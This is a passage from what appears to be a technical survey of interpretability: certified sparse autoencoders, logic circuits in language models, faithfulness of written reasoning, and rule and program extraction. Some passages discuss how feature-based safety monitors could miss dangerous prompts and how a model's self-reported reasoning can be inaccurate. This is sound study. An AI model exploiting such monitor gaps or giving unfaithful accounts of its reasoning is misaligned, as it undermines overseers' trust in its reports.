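| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

Ladner and Althoff emphasise that overlap falls by 73% for minor changes and 95% for major ones. These figures are for the lowest-scoring layer of all, which is in GPT-2's autoencoder.

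The numbers in the table also come from a search over a range of activations, rather than from measurements on real sentences. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations of all its paraphrases, drew the smallest box that contains them, and searched the box for the point that changed the features most. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, and a point that combines the first entry from one paraphrase with the second from another may not correspond to any sentence.

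Their main example uses the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online". Four of the eight strongest features on "culture" in Gemma 2 2B have biological labels, such as mold growth. The permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". All four biological features disappear from the top eight, but only after a search within the box for activations that suppress them. The experiment shows that such activations lie close to those of harmless paraphrases. It doesn't show whether anyone could write a sentence that produces them, which is what matters for a safety monitor.

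### Certifying a replacement network

A replacement network needs more than stable features to be trustworthy. An autoencoder whose large constants kept the same 20 features active on every input would have perfect overlap but reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the difference between the replacement and the original. A replacement is δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activations if, for every h in H, no entry of the difference exceeds δ in absolute value. The difference is h − SAE(h) for a sparse autoencoder and MLP(h) − TC(h) for a transcoder.

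The verifier, CORA, runs the two parts side by side and bounds their difference directly. This gives tighter limits than bounding each output separately, because much of their shared dependence on h cancels, as v₁ and v₂ did. CORA describes sets of activations as zonotopes, which consist of a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move by a limited amount. GPT-2's replacement networks have 24,576 features, and tracking a set in that many dimensions would be slow, so the researchers find the range of each feature, approximate φ by a straight line over that range, and multiply W_enc, the slopes and W_dec into a single 768 × 768 matrix plus an error term. Verifying one layer for one sentence takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

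They repeat the query with different values of δ to find the smallest limit the verifier can prove. They also search for activations with a large difference, so the true worst case lies between the largest difference they find and the smallest limit they prove. For the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B's autoencoder with minor changes, the median largest difference found is 0.055 and the median smallest limit proved is 0.225. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proved limit is below 1, but paraphrasing changes the model's activations by about as much, which makes the limit less reassuring.

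Both limits rise in later layers of all the models. Since the differences found by direct search also rise, the increase is not just due to loose bounds. But δ is an absolute number, and every layer adds to the residual stream, so part of the increase may reflect larger activations.

### Training for a smaller bound

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors. Retraining reduced the median certified bound by about 90%. The new autoencoder also used fewer features on ordinary sentences, an average of 13.9 instead of 74.4.

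What remains is still large. After retraining, the median bound is about 50, whereas the boxes around the paraphrases have a median radius of only 0.69. The autoencoder's possible error in a single entry is therefore about 70 times the variation that the boxes allow. The gain also depends on the size of the region, as a second experiment with boxes of equal radius shows:

| Radius | Median bound, original | Median bound, retrained |
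|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

At the smallest radius, retraining made the bound almost three times as large. Much of the bound in such a small box probably comes from the error at the centre, which suggests that retraining traded accuracy in reconstructing ordinary activations for more predictable behaviour further away. Ladner and Althoff report that the error on unaltered sentences grew slightly.

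Retraining did little to make the features more stable. To prove that a feature stays among the top 20, the verifier calculates the feature's lowest possible value in the box and counts how many other features could reach that value. If fewer than 20 could, the feature must stay in the top 20. Only two or three of the original 20 pass this test. More may in fact stay, because the test assumes that all the competing features could reach their highest values at the same time.

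Unstable features do not necessarily mean the autoencoder is wrong. The researchers found that the model itself changes its next-word prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model treats two sentences differently, a faithful account of it should differ too. Some of the replacements may also have changed the meaning, because the synonyms come from a dictionary that lists several senses of each word.

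None of these results covers a whole language model. A proof that starts from a set of sentences would have to track the possible activations through every earlier layer, and the limits on them become too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff instead construct a separate box at each layer from recorded activations. They propose to link the layers by proving that every possible output of one block lies in the box for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this. In the table above, a fivefold increase in radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the retrained bound about 190-fold, so boxes large enough to link the layers would probably also raise the bound sharply.

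### Agreement and meaning

Even a perfect certificate would establish only that two networks agree. Any activation h equals ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), so we can build an autoencoder for GPT-2 that reconstructs every activation exactly with 1,536 features, two for each entry of the residual stream. It is δ-equivalent to the model with δ = 0 on any set, but it explains nothing, because its features are just the positive and negative parts of the original numbers. Similarly, the full network is an input-robust circuit for itself, and a copy of it satisfies the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues.

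A certificate doesn't guarantee that the features' labels are accurate either. Usually, a language model labels a feature after reading texts that activate the feature. Ladner and Althoff cite work in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights got similar label scores to autoencoders trained on real models. They also point out that a replacement network may have no feature for something dangerous, in which case a monitor that reads features would miss it.

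A verifier could test a feature's label only if somebody defined the label as a condition on the input. The carry in binary increment can be defined this way, since it is 1 exactly when all the bits to the right are 1. A verifier could then check whether any input makes a direction in the network differ from the carry. Nobody has a comparable definition of "mold growth", so anyone who states a safety requirement in terms of such a feature needs separate evidence that the feature tracks the concept.

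## How do language models carry out logical inferences?

Logic determines which conclusions follow from given premises, so researchers can generate any number of logic problems with known answers, change one premise at a time, and see which parts of a network respond. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) did this with a small transformer trained only on such problems and with three language models trained on ordinary text.

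A typical problem consists of two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", three facts (A is true, B is false and D is true), and a question about the truth value of C. The network should answer with a short proof: A is true, A or B implies C, so C is true. The second rule is a distraction here, but the network needs it instead of the first when the question is about E.

The first letter of the proof is the hardest to produce, because before writing "A" the network has to find the rule that ends in C, find the facts about A and B, and choose the one that makes "A or B" true. Hong and colleagues therefore focused on what happens just before the network writes that letter.

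### A small transformer trained on the problem

The small transformer has three layers with three attention heads each and no MLPs. It was the smallest size the researchers tried that solved every test problem. Its problems are slightly longer, and each has two chains, with the rules in random order. One chain is branched, such as "K implies D", "V implies E" and "D or E implies A", and the other is plain, such as "P implies T" and "T implies S".

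The network first distinguishes questions about the plain chain from questions about the branched one. At the position of the queried variable, the second layer's attention output has a positive component along one direction for the plain chain and a negative component for the branched chain. For the plain chain, the third layer then puts over 90% of its attention on that position, where a linear probe can already read the correct first letter with over 97% accuracy. For the branched chain, the third layer puts less than 5% of its attention there and attends to the rules and facts instead.

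Interventions confirmed that this direction controls the third layer. The researchers averaged the second layer's attention output over 1,000 questions about the plain chain, then subtracted this average during 500 new plain-chain questions. The network then consistently wrote the first letter of a proof about the branched chain. Adding the average during questions about the branched chain moved the third layer's attention to the queried variable, but did not reliably make the network start a proof about the plain chain.

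In the first intervention, the question still named a variable from the plain chain, so the third layer evidently found the branched chain without being given the name of its last variable. Perhaps this was possible because each problem contains only one rule with "and" or "or". If so, the network relies on a regularity of its training problems and might fail on a problem with two branched chains, even though the logic would be no harder.

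### Four kinds of heads in pre-trained models

The three language models were Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. Each prompt contained four or six solved examples before the problem. Mistral wrote correct proofs for about 70% of problems with "or", and the smaller Gemma for about 83%. The larger Gemma's problems also included "and", and it wrote correct proofs for 86% of them.

To find the relevant heads, Hong and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the queried variable. If the question changes from C to E, the first letter of the proof should change from A to D. They copied each head's output from one run into the other and measured how far the scores moved from A towards D. In the smaller Gemma, the few heads with large effects fall into four groups. The table gives the attention of a typical head in each group, leaving out the solved examples.

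| Kind of head | What it mainly reads | Share of its attention |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | the conclusion of the queried rule | over 85% |
| Mover | the queried variable in the question | about 50% |
| Fact-processing | the sentence with the relevant fact | about 60% |
| Decision | the letter that should start the proof | about 80% |

Attention shows where a head reads, but not whether the model uses what it reads, so the researchers tested some of these roles with separate interventions. For the rule-locating heads, they swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. They then ran the original prompt with individual heads' keys replaced by those from the swapped prompt, so that any head that locates the queried rule would attend to the wrong place. The rule-locating heads had the largest effect on the answer. When the researchers swapped the truth values of the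 facts instead, the fact-processing heads had the largest effect.

They also let 13 heads run normally and, from the queried variable onwards, froze all the others at their values from the other question. The 13 heads preserved 94% of the difference between the scores for A and D. Without the decision heads, the model preferred D about as strongly as it had preferred A.

The 94% figure compares A with D, which belong to different rules, so a circuit that found the right rule but couldn't choose between A and B would also pass. The frozen heads' outputs come from a prompt with the same facts and rules, so they can still supply anything the model computed about those. The test shows that 13 heads are enough to direct the model to the right rule, but not that they evaluate "or" by themselves.

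An experiment on the larger Gemma varies the logical operator. When A is true and B is false, changing "A or B implies C" to "A and B implies C" means the proof should begin with B instead of A. Two of the heads with a strong effect on this change attend to the word "and" or "or". Hong and colleagues found no such heads in the smaller model, but they had tested it only on "or", so the correct answer never depended on which operator appeared. The difference may therefore come from the task rather than the model's size.

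All three models carry out most of this inference only after they reach the question, a pattern the researchers call lazy reasoning. The small transformer had prepared part of the answer by the second layer.

### Working backwards through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied longer chains of inference. Their network takes the shuffled edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and outputs the path from the root to the goal. If we read each edge A→B as "A implies B", the path is a proof that the root implies the goal.

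Some nodes have two children, only one of which leads to the goal, so the network has to find the route before it writes the first step. It has six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Suppose the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, with 4 as the root and 9 as the goal. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, and the goal to the last position in the prompt. The second layer's head finds the edge that ends in 9 and retrieves its start, 5. The third layer finds the edge that ends in 5 and retrieves 2, and the next two layers retrieve 8 and 4. The last position now holds the route, so the network can output 8 after 4. With six layers, it can take at most five of these backward steps.

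The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing. Under the account, the output of the third layer's head should depend only on which node lies two edges above the goal, so they replaced it with the output from a different tree that has the same node there. They did the same for the other layers. Performance stayed close to 100% for paths of up to five edges, so little in the heads' outputs affects performance apart from the identity of these nodes.

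For longer paths, the network also works backwards from other nodes, using positions whose tokens (commas, for example) hold no other useful information, and then joins the pieces. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a small effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. The last two layers also add a heuristic: they raise the scores of the current node's non-leaf children, which helps because a leaf that isn't the goal can't be on the path. The network therefore uses a correct procedure up to a certain depth and relies partly on this heuristic beyond it.

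In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated the experiment after removing a statistical bias from how the trees were generated. Their network reached 99.9% accuracy and worked backwards in the same way.

### Syllogisms and beliefs

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how models complete a pattern common in ordinary language: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". A model passes if it gives C a higher score than B. The study focuses mainly on GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 345 million parameters.

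This model at first favours B, the wrong answer, because some heads repeat the word that followed "A are" in the first premise. These heads are a variant of induction heads, the pairs of heads described earlier that complete repeated sequences. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and one head in layer 11 then lowers B's score. Later heads copy C to the end, and C gets the highest score. The model therefore reaches the right answer by correcting a copying error, which Kim and colleagues say is not how a human expert would reason.

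The researchers found the suppressing head by replacing the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then restoring activations from the original run. The head's weights lower the score of whichever of the 26 letters it attends to. Removing the circuit's heads damaged performance, and keeping only those heads restored it completely. Both results held when numbers replaced the letters and when "each … is" replaced "all … are".

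With real words, the circuit was still necessary but not always sufficient. Alone, it restored most of the model's performance when the premises were true, such as "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal". It did not when a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond", which imply that all pilots are blond. Because the circuit did worse alone than with the other heads, those heads together must have supported the valid answer. This counts against the researchers' suspicion that heads storing beliefs about the world interfere, since removing heads that pulled the model towards the believable answer, "people", should have helped.

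A second experiment is better evidence that content interferes. The subject of the syllogism doesn't affect whether C or B is correct, so replacing A with another subject should change nothing. With letters, the average difference between the scores of C and B hardly changed. With words, it fell by 0.66, a drop about three times the original difference, so the wrong answer now scored higher on average. The effect varied greatly between examples.

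Newer models also did worse with words than with letters. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed every syllogism written with letters. When the syllogisms used words, it completed 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the figures were 100%, 99% and 90%. Llama suppressed the repeated term in a similar way to GPT-2 Medium, while Qwen did so at a different position in the text.

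The circuit also does not generalize to all syllogisms. GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60% on only four of the 15 forms that are valid whatever the terms mean, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. The model scored 4% on Camestres (all C are B, no A are B, so no A are C). Guessing between two terms would give 50%, so the model almost always chose the repeated term. The study doesn't include invalid arguments, which would be a useful test. "All A are B" and "All C are B" don't imply that all A are C, but a circuit that suppresses the repeated term and copies the other would still answer C.

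### Which findings held in later models

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 11 rules of propositional logic, some in two-step problems. They tested two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In one example, A is true, B is false, and C is defined as "not A or not B". The model has to say whether C is true without writing any steps.

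Chen and colleagues found support for the division of labour between layers by replacing the activations of one part of the prompt at a time with an average. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, replacing the formula in middle layers, and replacing the question in late layers. The order was the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't merely follow the order of the text.

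Lazy reasoning had less support. When the researchers changed a fact and then restored the original middle-layer activations at the formula's last token, the model's output moved back towards the original answer. Information that depends on the facts had therefore reached the formula before the model processed the question. Deferring the work until the question avoids processing the wrong rule in Hong and colleagues' problems, but it has no such benefit in the example from Chen and colleagues, which has only one formula.

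The evidence about individual heads is good for Qwen3 but poor for Mistral and Llama. In Qwen3 8B, removing the most important heads of three kinds lowered accuracy from 96.6% to as little as 52.2%, far more than removing other heads did. Mistral lost accuracy whichever heads the researchers removed. Llama started at 60.2% and fell to almost exactly 55.2% in nearly every condition, as would happen if it had begun giving the same answer to every question.

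The researchers analysed only pairs in which the model got both the original and the altered problem right. That was about 75% of pairs for Qwen3, but only 35–40% for Llama and Mistral. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so many of the pairs analysed for Llama and Mistral may be lucky guesses.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models as they wrote out their reasoning steps. In each step, a model named one or more known facts, applied a numbered rule and added the conclusion to a list. The models were mostly confident about the format, and their uncertainty was concentrated in choosing which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply.

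For each choice, the researchers changed the fact or rule behind it, then restored the original activations of one head at a time. They found that heads in earlier layers read the facts and rules and heads in later layers make the choices, much as Hong and colleagues had found. In Llama, restoring a single head raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

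Removing about 3% of all heads, chosen for their importance to the three choices, reduced the accuracy of the written steps almost to zero in all four models. Removing a random 3% did much less harm. After the targeted removal, the models still produced text in the right format. Phi-4's final answers were correct 44.6% of the time on a benchmark with two possible answers and 29.2% on one with three, which the researchers attribute mainly to guessing after an incorrect chain of steps.

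These heads are not specialised for logic, since removing them also harmed performance on a general knowledge test more than removing random heads did. Many of them find facts and rules in the prompt, which is useful in many tasks. Nguyen and colleagues looked mainly at how a model chooses its next step. Once the model has written the fact and the rule, it only has to copy the rule's conclusion, which the models usually did with high confidence.

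### Applying a rule or matching a pattern

Modus ponens is the rule that lets us conclude Q from P and "P implies Q". Suppose a model reads that A is true, that A implies B and that B implies C, and has to say whether C is true. Applying modus ponens twice shows that C is true. Modus ponens is itself a pattern, so it is useful to distinguish a network that matches the logical form from one that matches something that only tends to accompany the right answer.

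For the first step of the inference, the network has to find a rule whose condition is A and check that A is true. An induction head can find the rule by matching A to its earlier occurrence in "A implies B" and retrieving the B that follows. But it would retrieve B even if A were false, so something else in the network has to check that A is true.

To carry out the second step, the network has to establish that B is true and infer C from it. It could also take a shortcut to C by detecting that B occurs in both rules, as GPT-2 Medium does with syllogisms, without representing B as true. But a network that works backwards from C to B to A, and then checks that A is true, has still found the same proof.

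At the last step, the model could answer "true" just because C follows an arrow. Maltoni and Ferrara found an even simpler shortcut by accident. They trained a two-layer network to determine whether one letter implies another, given five rules. In their first version of the data, every broken chain contained one more distinct letter than an unbroken one. The network learned to count the letters, and this showed in its answers only on tests designed to detect it.

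Five changes to the problem can separate these possibilities:

| Test | Change to the problem | Correct answer | Shortcut that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New symbols | rename A, B and C as Q, X and M | M is true | remembering familiar pairs |
| Longer chain | add "C implies D" and "D implies E", and ask about E | E is true | always taking two steps |
| False fact | state that A is false | C is undetermined | following arrows without checking A |
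| Absurd content | use premises that are false in reality | C still follows | answering from knowledge of the world |
| Changed intermediate step | replace the network's state for B with one from a run where B is not established | C is no longer established | any route that bypasses B |

No network described here has passed all five tests. Several handle random letters, but the letters were usually familiar ones in new combinations. Brinkmann and colleagues' network partly fails the length test because it guesses on long paths. Having too few layers may not be the reason. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that six layers would be more than enough for a path of 15 edges if each layer could double the length of the paths it had found. The syllogism results show that many models do worse on absurd content.

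The last test is the most informative because it checks the inference itself and not just the answer. Causal scrubbing came close to it in the tree network, but the researchers replaced each intermediate node with the same node from another tree and checked that nothing changed. A stricter version would insert a different node and check that the network continues from it. Even that wouldn't show that networks use modus ponens in general, because the 2-SAT network described earlier gives nearly perfect answers by trying out assignments, without using rules of inference.

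### Do written steps show how the model got its answer?

A model's written proof can be correct without following the order in which the model worked. In Hong and colleagues' problems, the proof gives the fact, then the rule, then the conclusion, but the attention heads start from the question, find the rule, and only then find the fact. Similarly, the tree network finds its path by starting from the goal, then writes it starting from the root.

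In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When asked how it had added two numbers, a model described the school method of carrying a digit. It had actually computed different aspects of the sum in parallel and combined them. A model's account of its own method can therefore be wrong. But because the model gave this account after answering, the example doesn't show that steps written before an answer have no influence on it.

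Some networks clearly use the steps they write out to reach their answer. Maltoni and Ferrara trained another two-layer network, with one head per layer and no MLPs, to write out the chain of rules before saying whether the conclusion follows. After it writes "A implies", the second layer's head finds the given rule "A implies B" and retrieves B. The network then copies B to the start of the next rule and searches again. At the end, a head checks whether the goal appears among the conclusions the network has written. The search head puts over 99% of its attention on the expected token.

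This network needs the text as its memory. A larger, six-layer network trained on up to 150,000 examples to give only the final answer memorised the examples and did little better than chance on new ones. The order of the text matters too. The two-layer design reached only 54% when it wrote tree paths from the root to the goal, but 99.7% when it wrote them from the goal to the root, because each step then has only one possible continuation. The transformer that Pan and colleagues constructed for 3-SAT is also designed to depend on its written assumptions and deductions.

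Maltoni and Ferrara based their account on attention patterns and decoded activations, without interventions. A simple intervention would be to change a written B to D and see whether the next rule starts with D, as the account predicts.

Whether a model relies on its written steps to reach an answer depends partly on whether it could solve the problem without them. A model that can solve a two-step problem in a single pass may have the answer before it writes the first step. Chen and colleagues left out written steps for this reason, and cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that a written rationale need not reflect the computation behind an answer.

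Logic can be used to check whether a model's written steps are valid, but not how the model produced them. VeriCoT, a method from 2025, translates each step of a model's reasoning into first-order logic and uses an automated solver to test whether it follows from the premises and the earlier steps. Suppose a model writes, "A is true, and A implies B, so B is true. B implies C, so C is true." This text would pass whether the model used each sentence to produce the next, settled on C in advance, or chose "true" by counting letters and then wrote a proof to match, because VeriCoT checks only the text.

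Such a check could still catch the incorrect chains that Phi-4 wrote after losing 3% of its heads, including those that happened to end in the right answer. It may not matter how the model found an argument if a person just needs a valid one for a conclusion, but a valid argument doesn't necessarily reveal why the model gave its answer.

Researchers have to change the text or the activations to find out whether the text produced the answer. They could replace "B is true" with "B is false" and let the model continue. If the answer changes, it depends on that sentence, at least in the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the sentence, or it may have detected the error and used the premises instead. Patching can help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the final answer depends on activations at the altered sentence or at the original premises.

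## Can rules be extracted from a network without a specification to start from?

For a single neuron, they can. Suppose a trained neuron computes step(2a + b + c − 2.5), where a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and nobody has told us what it is for. We can list all eight cases:

| a | b | c | 2a + b + c − 2.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
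| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The output is 1 in the last three rows, which gives the formula "(a and not b and c) or (a and b and not c) or (a and b and c)". This simplifies to "a and (b or c)". We could also have read the formula from the weights. Together b and c contribute at most 2, which is below the threshold of 2.5, so a has to be 1. When a is 1, either b or c is enough to pass the threshold.

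The formula is short and agrees with the neuron on every input, but it doesn't describe the neuron's steps. The neuron adds everything once and compares the total with 2.5, without ever computing "b or c". A rule extracted from a larger network may agree with the network only on the tested data, and it may be too long to read.

Even a single neuron can require a very long rule. If a neuron has 20 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 9.5, its output is 1 when at least ten inputs are 1. Written as conjunctions joined by "or", this rule needs 184,756 conjunctions, one for each choice of ten inputs. In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik proposed "M-of-N" rules, which express the same condition as "at least 10 of these 20". They extracted such rules from knowledge-based networks, which are built from hand-written rules and then trained. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from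 Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, removes the groups that matter little, and retrains the network. This makes the search for rules much faster, but the rules then describe the altered network and may only approximate the original.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network can read strings of any length, so no table can list its output for every input. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted finite automata from such networks with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by asking a "teacher" whether given strings belong to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must supply a string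 that the automaton gets wrong.

The trained network can serve as the teacher for the first kind of question, because we can run it on the string. The second kind is harder, since there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second automaton to compare with the proposed one. They divide the network's internal states into regions and treat each region as one state of the second automaton. At first, a single region covers all the internal states.

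Suppose the network computes parity and L* has proposed the correct automaton, with the states "even" and "odd". The empty string and the string "1" leave the network in the same region but lead to different states in the L* automaton, so either that automaton or the one built from the regions must be wrong, or both. To find out which, the method runs both strings through the network, which rejects the empty string and accepts "1". The region was therefore too coarse, and a classifier splits it in two. If the network had given both strings the same answer, the L* automaton would have been wrong, and the string it misclassified would have gone back to L* as a counterexample.

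Every counterexample comes from an actual run, so each state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. However, the two automata can agree and both be wrong about the network. For some networks the process takes very long and produces automata with more than 30,000 states, so the researchers limit the time or size and keep the last automaton that L* proposed.

The network's internal states guide the search, but the extracted automaton describes only which strings the network accepts. L* merges two strings into one state if it finds no continuation that separates them, even if they produce different activations in the network. The method is still good at finding mistakes. Weiss and colleagues applied it to networks with 100% accuracy on training and test data, and found that some had not learned the intended language.

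### Rules from patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues extract rules from classifiers. Their smallest example is a network that assigns irises to three species using four measurements of each flower. It has two hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the data cover 150 flowers. The method works as follows:

1. For each species, find the second-layer neurons that are active for at least 95% of its flowers and are not shared with another species. Setosa has five such neurons, virginica has two and versicolor has none.
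2. For each of these neurons, choose the three first-layer neurons that contribute most to it on average.
3. For each chosen neuron, find the threshold that best separates the species from the others. The predicate P₃, for example, is true when neuron 3's activation reaches its threshold.
4. Run the flowers of each species through the network and record which combinations of true and false predicates occur. Joining these combinations with "or" gives the rule for the species.

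For setosa, P₃, P₄, P₁₀ and P₁₁ were all true for 39 of the 40 training flowers. Only P₄ was false for the other flower, so the researchers simplified the rule to "P₃ and P₁₀ and P₁₁". The rule for virginica is "P₅ and P₆ and P₉". Versicolor has no neurons of its own, and its rule is that P₃, P₄, P₈, P₁₀ and P₁₁ are all false.

The last stage, called grounding, translates the predicates into properties of the input. A first-layer neuron depends on a weighted sum of the measurements, so each predicate is a linear condition on them. An optimiser then searches for simple ranges that fit these conditions. For setosa, it returned a petal length of at most −0.743 in rescaled units. The rules were 95.83% accurate, compared with 96.67% for a decision tree fitted directly to the data.

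Before grounding, the rules made as many errors of each kind as the network did on the 150 flowers, but the simplified rules can conflict on other flowers. A flower satisfies the rules for both virginica and versicolor if P₅, P₆ and P₉ are true and the other predicates are false.

The researchers also applied the method to a network that reads handwritten digits (MNIST) and to ResNet50, a large image classifier:

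| Network | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Average combinations per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test images | 97.64% | 89.38% | 1,636.5 |
| ResNet50 | 76.13% | 71.27% | 236 |

The MNIST rules are too long to read. There are about 6,000 training images of each digit, so the method records roughly one combination for every four images, which is closer to a list of cases than to a rule. Given the accuracy figures, the rules and the network must also disagree on at least 8% of the test images. The rules may give no answer for some of these images, because the images match no digit's rule or more than one. Grounding the predicates as pixel templates lowered accuracy to 83.44%.

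For ResNet50, the rules start from the last hidden layer and so leave out almost all of the network's computation. To find out what a predicate responds to, the researchers locate the part of an image that activates it, mask that part and check that the predicate becomes false. They then name what many such parts have in common. One resulting rule is that a nose, ears and legs imply an English springer spaniel.

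This rule held for all 892 springer images, but a beagle also has a nose, ears and legs. Either the predicates are more specific than their names, or the rule would often apply to the wrong breed, and we can't tell which from springer images alone. The names also depend partly on judgement. For photographs of garbage trucks, Geng and colleagues first describe predicate 1196 as responding to the surroundings, such as the road, and later as responding to the body of the truck.

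### From a recurrent network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to recover the steps as well as the outputs. Their method, MIPS, trains the smallest recurrent network it can find for a task and then turns it into Python code. In a network that adds two binary numbers one digit at a time, the internal states form four tight clusters, enough to store two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters with two bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. If c and d are the current input digits and b is the second stored bit, each step of the program computes:

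- the output digit, b ⊕ c ⊕ d
- the new value of b, which is 1 when b + c + d is greater than 1

So b is the carry. MIPS found it without being given an algorithm, whereas Lu and colleagues looked for a carry because their specification included one.

MIPS first simplifies the network by changing the coordinates of its internal state, which leaves the outputs the same, and by rounding weights that are almost whole numbers. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has read, the simplified program stores those numbers and adds them, while the unsimplified program starts with constants such as 198, −11 and 483 and mixes its five variables at every step. The code therefore describes the network's steps only up to a change of coordinates, much as DAS finds variables along rotated directions.

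MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The benchmark includes only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, yet MIPS failed to extract a correct program from nearly half of the networks. Extraction failed for some because their clusters were too noisy. Others, such as those that find the most frequent number, seem to store continuous quantities instead of bits or whole numbers.

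Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a program verifier, to prove that the extracted adder is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof applies to the code, not to the network. They tested networks on batches of 65,536 examples, each covering at most a sixteenth of the possible pairs of ten-digit binary numbers. To extend the proof to the network, a verifier could check that every state near one of the four clusters moves close to the correct next cluster. This would take 16 queries, one for each combination of a cluster and a pair of input digits, plus a check that each cluster produces the right output.

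The search for labels quickly becomes impractical. Three bits need eight clusters, which can be labelled in 40,320 ways, and four bits need 16, which can be labelled in about 21 trillion.

### Transformers trained to become programs

Researchers can also restrict a network before training so that it translates exactly into a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream. An attention head can compare one variable with another, then either copy a value from one position or count the matches. The MLPs are lookup tables. During training, the network can mix several options, such as which variable a head reads, but each mixture gradually narrows to a single choice. The final network converts into a Python program that produces the same outputs by the same steps.

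These programs can still be hard to understand. One that sorts sequences of up to eight tokens has about 300 lines, not counting a table of weights that turns its variables into an answer. Part of it checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, and makes that answer more likely if it finds one. The whole program is a collection of such heuristics. By comparison, a short RASP program can sort with two layers and one attention head.

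Readable code isn't necessarily correct either. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examines a program that counts how often each symbol occurs in its input. The program scored 100% on a random test, but a solver found that it gives the wrong answer for an input of seven 4s. The error can be traced in the code: the program counts the seven 4s correctly, but its list of possible answers stops at six because no training example required a seven. Five new networks, trained with added examples of larger counts, each gave the right answer on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven symbols.

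A harder task was to list the symbols in order of frequency. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to the scores for the second place. Without the program's count of 4s, 3 would score 15.9 and 4 would score 15.8. The program correctly counts four 4s, but this count lowers the score of 3 by 8.6 and that of 4 by only 1.4, so 4 wins. This explains one error in a program of more than 2,000 lines with 96 learned components. The researchers did not recover the program's general method for ranking symbols, if it has one.

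The network and program also match exactly only after all the choices have become discrete. At one point in training, a network for addition that could still mix options got 90.5% of answers completely right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2% right. Exhaustive checks can also take too long. For one of the other tasks, the solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours.

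### Decompiling ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers, trained in the usual way, into RASP. The translation is exact if the network's rescaling steps can be replaced with fixed linear maps. Information about tokens and positions reaches each layer by many paths through the attention heads and MLPs. Because the residual stream is a sum, the translation can give each path its own variable. The attention weights then become tables that a person can read, showing, for example, how strongly each token attends to every other token.

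The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. When the task is to find the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network with four heads becomes a 56-line program, while a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines. The researchers therefore remove every part that has little effect on the output and, where they can, replace the remaining tables with simple operations such as "select equal tokens".

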